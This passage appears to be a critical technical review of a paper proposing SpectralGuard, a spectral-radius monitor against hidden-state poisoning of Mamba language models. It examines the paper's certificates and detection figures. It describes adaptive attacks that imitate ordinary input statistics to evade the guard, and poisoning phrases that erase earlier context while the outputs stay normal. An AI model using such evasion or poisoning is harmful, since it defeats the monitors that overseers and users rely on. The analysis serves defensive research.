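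The estimates of memory length are inconsistent too. Bonetto calculates a limit of about 1,150 tokens for a radius of 0.99 and 1.17 million for 0.98, although a smaller radius should mean a shorter memory. The attack supposedly cuts the second figure to 45 tokens by lowering the radius to 0.32. In the paper's formula, memory length is proportional to $1/\ln(1/\rho)$, other things being equal, so this change would shorten memory by a factor of about 56, not the roughly 26,000 that the reported figures imply.

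The default alarm threshold also does not suit every model. Zamba2, a hybrid with 2.7 billion parameters, had an average radius of 0.294 on ordinary text, so the default threshold would set off the alarm on typical inputs. A threshold of 0.271, chosen for this model, gave an F1 of 0.891. Bonetto suggests that Zamba2's attention layers handle part of its long-range memory. If so, a low radius in its recurrent layers may do less harm than in a pure Mamba model.

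### A certificate for very small changes

SpectralGuard also comes with a certificate based on a Lipschitz constant. Mamba computes each decay as $e^{-\alpha\Delta}$, where $\alpha$ is fixed and the step size $\Delta$ depends on the input. Bonetto proves that changing the step size by $d$ changes the radius by at most $Ld$, with $L$ about 22,000 for the 130-million-parameter model. An attacker who wants to move the radius by 0.01 must therefore change the step size by at least

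$$\frac{0.01}{22{,}000} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-7}.$$

The certificate rules out only changes smaller than this.

The constant is far larger than necessary. The slope of $e^{-\alpha\Delta}$ is never steeper than $\alpha$, and Bonetto takes the largest $\alpha$ to be about 1, so $L = 1$ would also be valid. The minimum change would then be 0.01. Even this tighter bound does not limit how much an attacker's text can change the step size, so it does not show that an attack is difficult.

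### The trained version and adaptive attacks

The headline F1 score of 0.961 comes from a simple trained classifier, a logistic regression that combines measurements from all 24 layers. The theorem is about a different detector. The logistic regression detected 245 of 250 attacks and raised 15 false alarms on 250 ordinary inputs. These are the 98% detection and 6% false-alarm rates from the earlier base-rate example, in which only 1.6% of alarms were real.

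The attacks in this test were apparently Wikipedia text with the words shuffled, since the tests on larger models used such text and reportedly followed the same protocol. A classifier could tell shuffled text from ordinary text without detecting memory loss.

Bonetto then tested attackers who knew about the guard. An attack designed to stay above the threshold reduced the single-layer version's F1 to 0.370, but the trained version still scored 0.950. The strongest attack also imitated the statistics of ordinary inputs across layers. It lowered the trained version's F1 to 0.842, with 80% of attacks detected and a 10% false-alarm rate, so an attacker who could keep trying would probably get through.

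Bonetto gives no accuracy results for inputs designed to evade the guard, so these figures do not show how well it stops successful attacks. In the single-layer adaptive test, attack inputs had an average radius of 0.910, compared with 0.894 for ordinary inputs. If these attack inputs still damage memory, the theorem's assumption is false; otherwise, the test only measured how well the guard detects harmless imitations of attacks.

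One family of attacks became harder to recognise from its wording as it became more damaging by Bonetto's measure. As the largest drop in radius grew from 0.08 to 0.56, the AUC of a detector based on wording fell from 0.91 to 0.70. This contradicts Bonetto's argument that attackers face a trade-off because text that lowers the radius more is easier to recognise.

The accuracy figures also need independent confirmation. Bonetto reports that the model solved 61.3% of school maths problems and 48% of programming tasks before the attack. The paper's main model has 130 million parameters, and general language models of that size normally solve very few such problems.

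### Monitoring only the output

A guard that checks only a model's output may not detect that the model has lost information from earlier in its input. Suppose a contract gives a deadline of 1 March, but after a poisoning phrase the model answers "1 May". The answer looks normal, so a filter can't detect the mistake without checking the contract.

Bonetto makes the more general claim that, for every detector that uses only outputs, some input lowers the radius below its critical value and still passes with probability arbitrarily close to 1. As stated, this is false for a detector that flags every output, so the theorem would need a limit on false alarms. The proof also assumes that an optimiser can find text that lowers the radius while keeping the outputs close to normal, which is most of what it has to prove.

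In Bonetto's tests, a filter that looks for improbable text caught 31% of attacks with a 2% false-alarm rate. A toxicity classifier caught 5%, which is unsurprising because forgetting does not make text toxic. These weak results do not prove that a guard needs access to the model's internal state, because in a control experiment with GPT-2, a classifier that used only the words of the prompt separated attacks from ordinary prompts perfectly. Bonetto attributes this to telltale wording in the prompt templates, but checking the input could still have been enough for that set of attacks.

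A defender could also test memory directly by placing a known fact before the untrusted text and asking the model to repeat it afterwards. This would catch a complete loss of memory, but it could miss an attack that erased a different fact and left that one intact.

### Certificates against forgetting

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of either guard. Xie and Alanwar cite hidden state poisoning as one reason to study long contexts, but their certificates cover altered text that comes before the document the model has to classify. In that setting, a model that forgets the earlier text is safer. A poisoning phrase instead comes after the information it erases, so a certificate against it would have to prove that the model retains that information.

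Such a proof would need a lower limit on the decays. In the first layer of the Mamba models that Xie and Alanwar study, the decay depends only on the current token and the three before it, so a program could try to bound the lowest decay any four tokens can produce. If a channel's decay never fell below 0.9, a ten-token phrase would leave at least about 35% of its old value. If it could fall to 0.3, the guarantee would be nearly worthless. Later layers are harder to bound because their inputs depend on the states of the layers below. Even if a value survived, the model might fail to use it. Neither Bonetto nor Xie and Alanwar compute such a limit.
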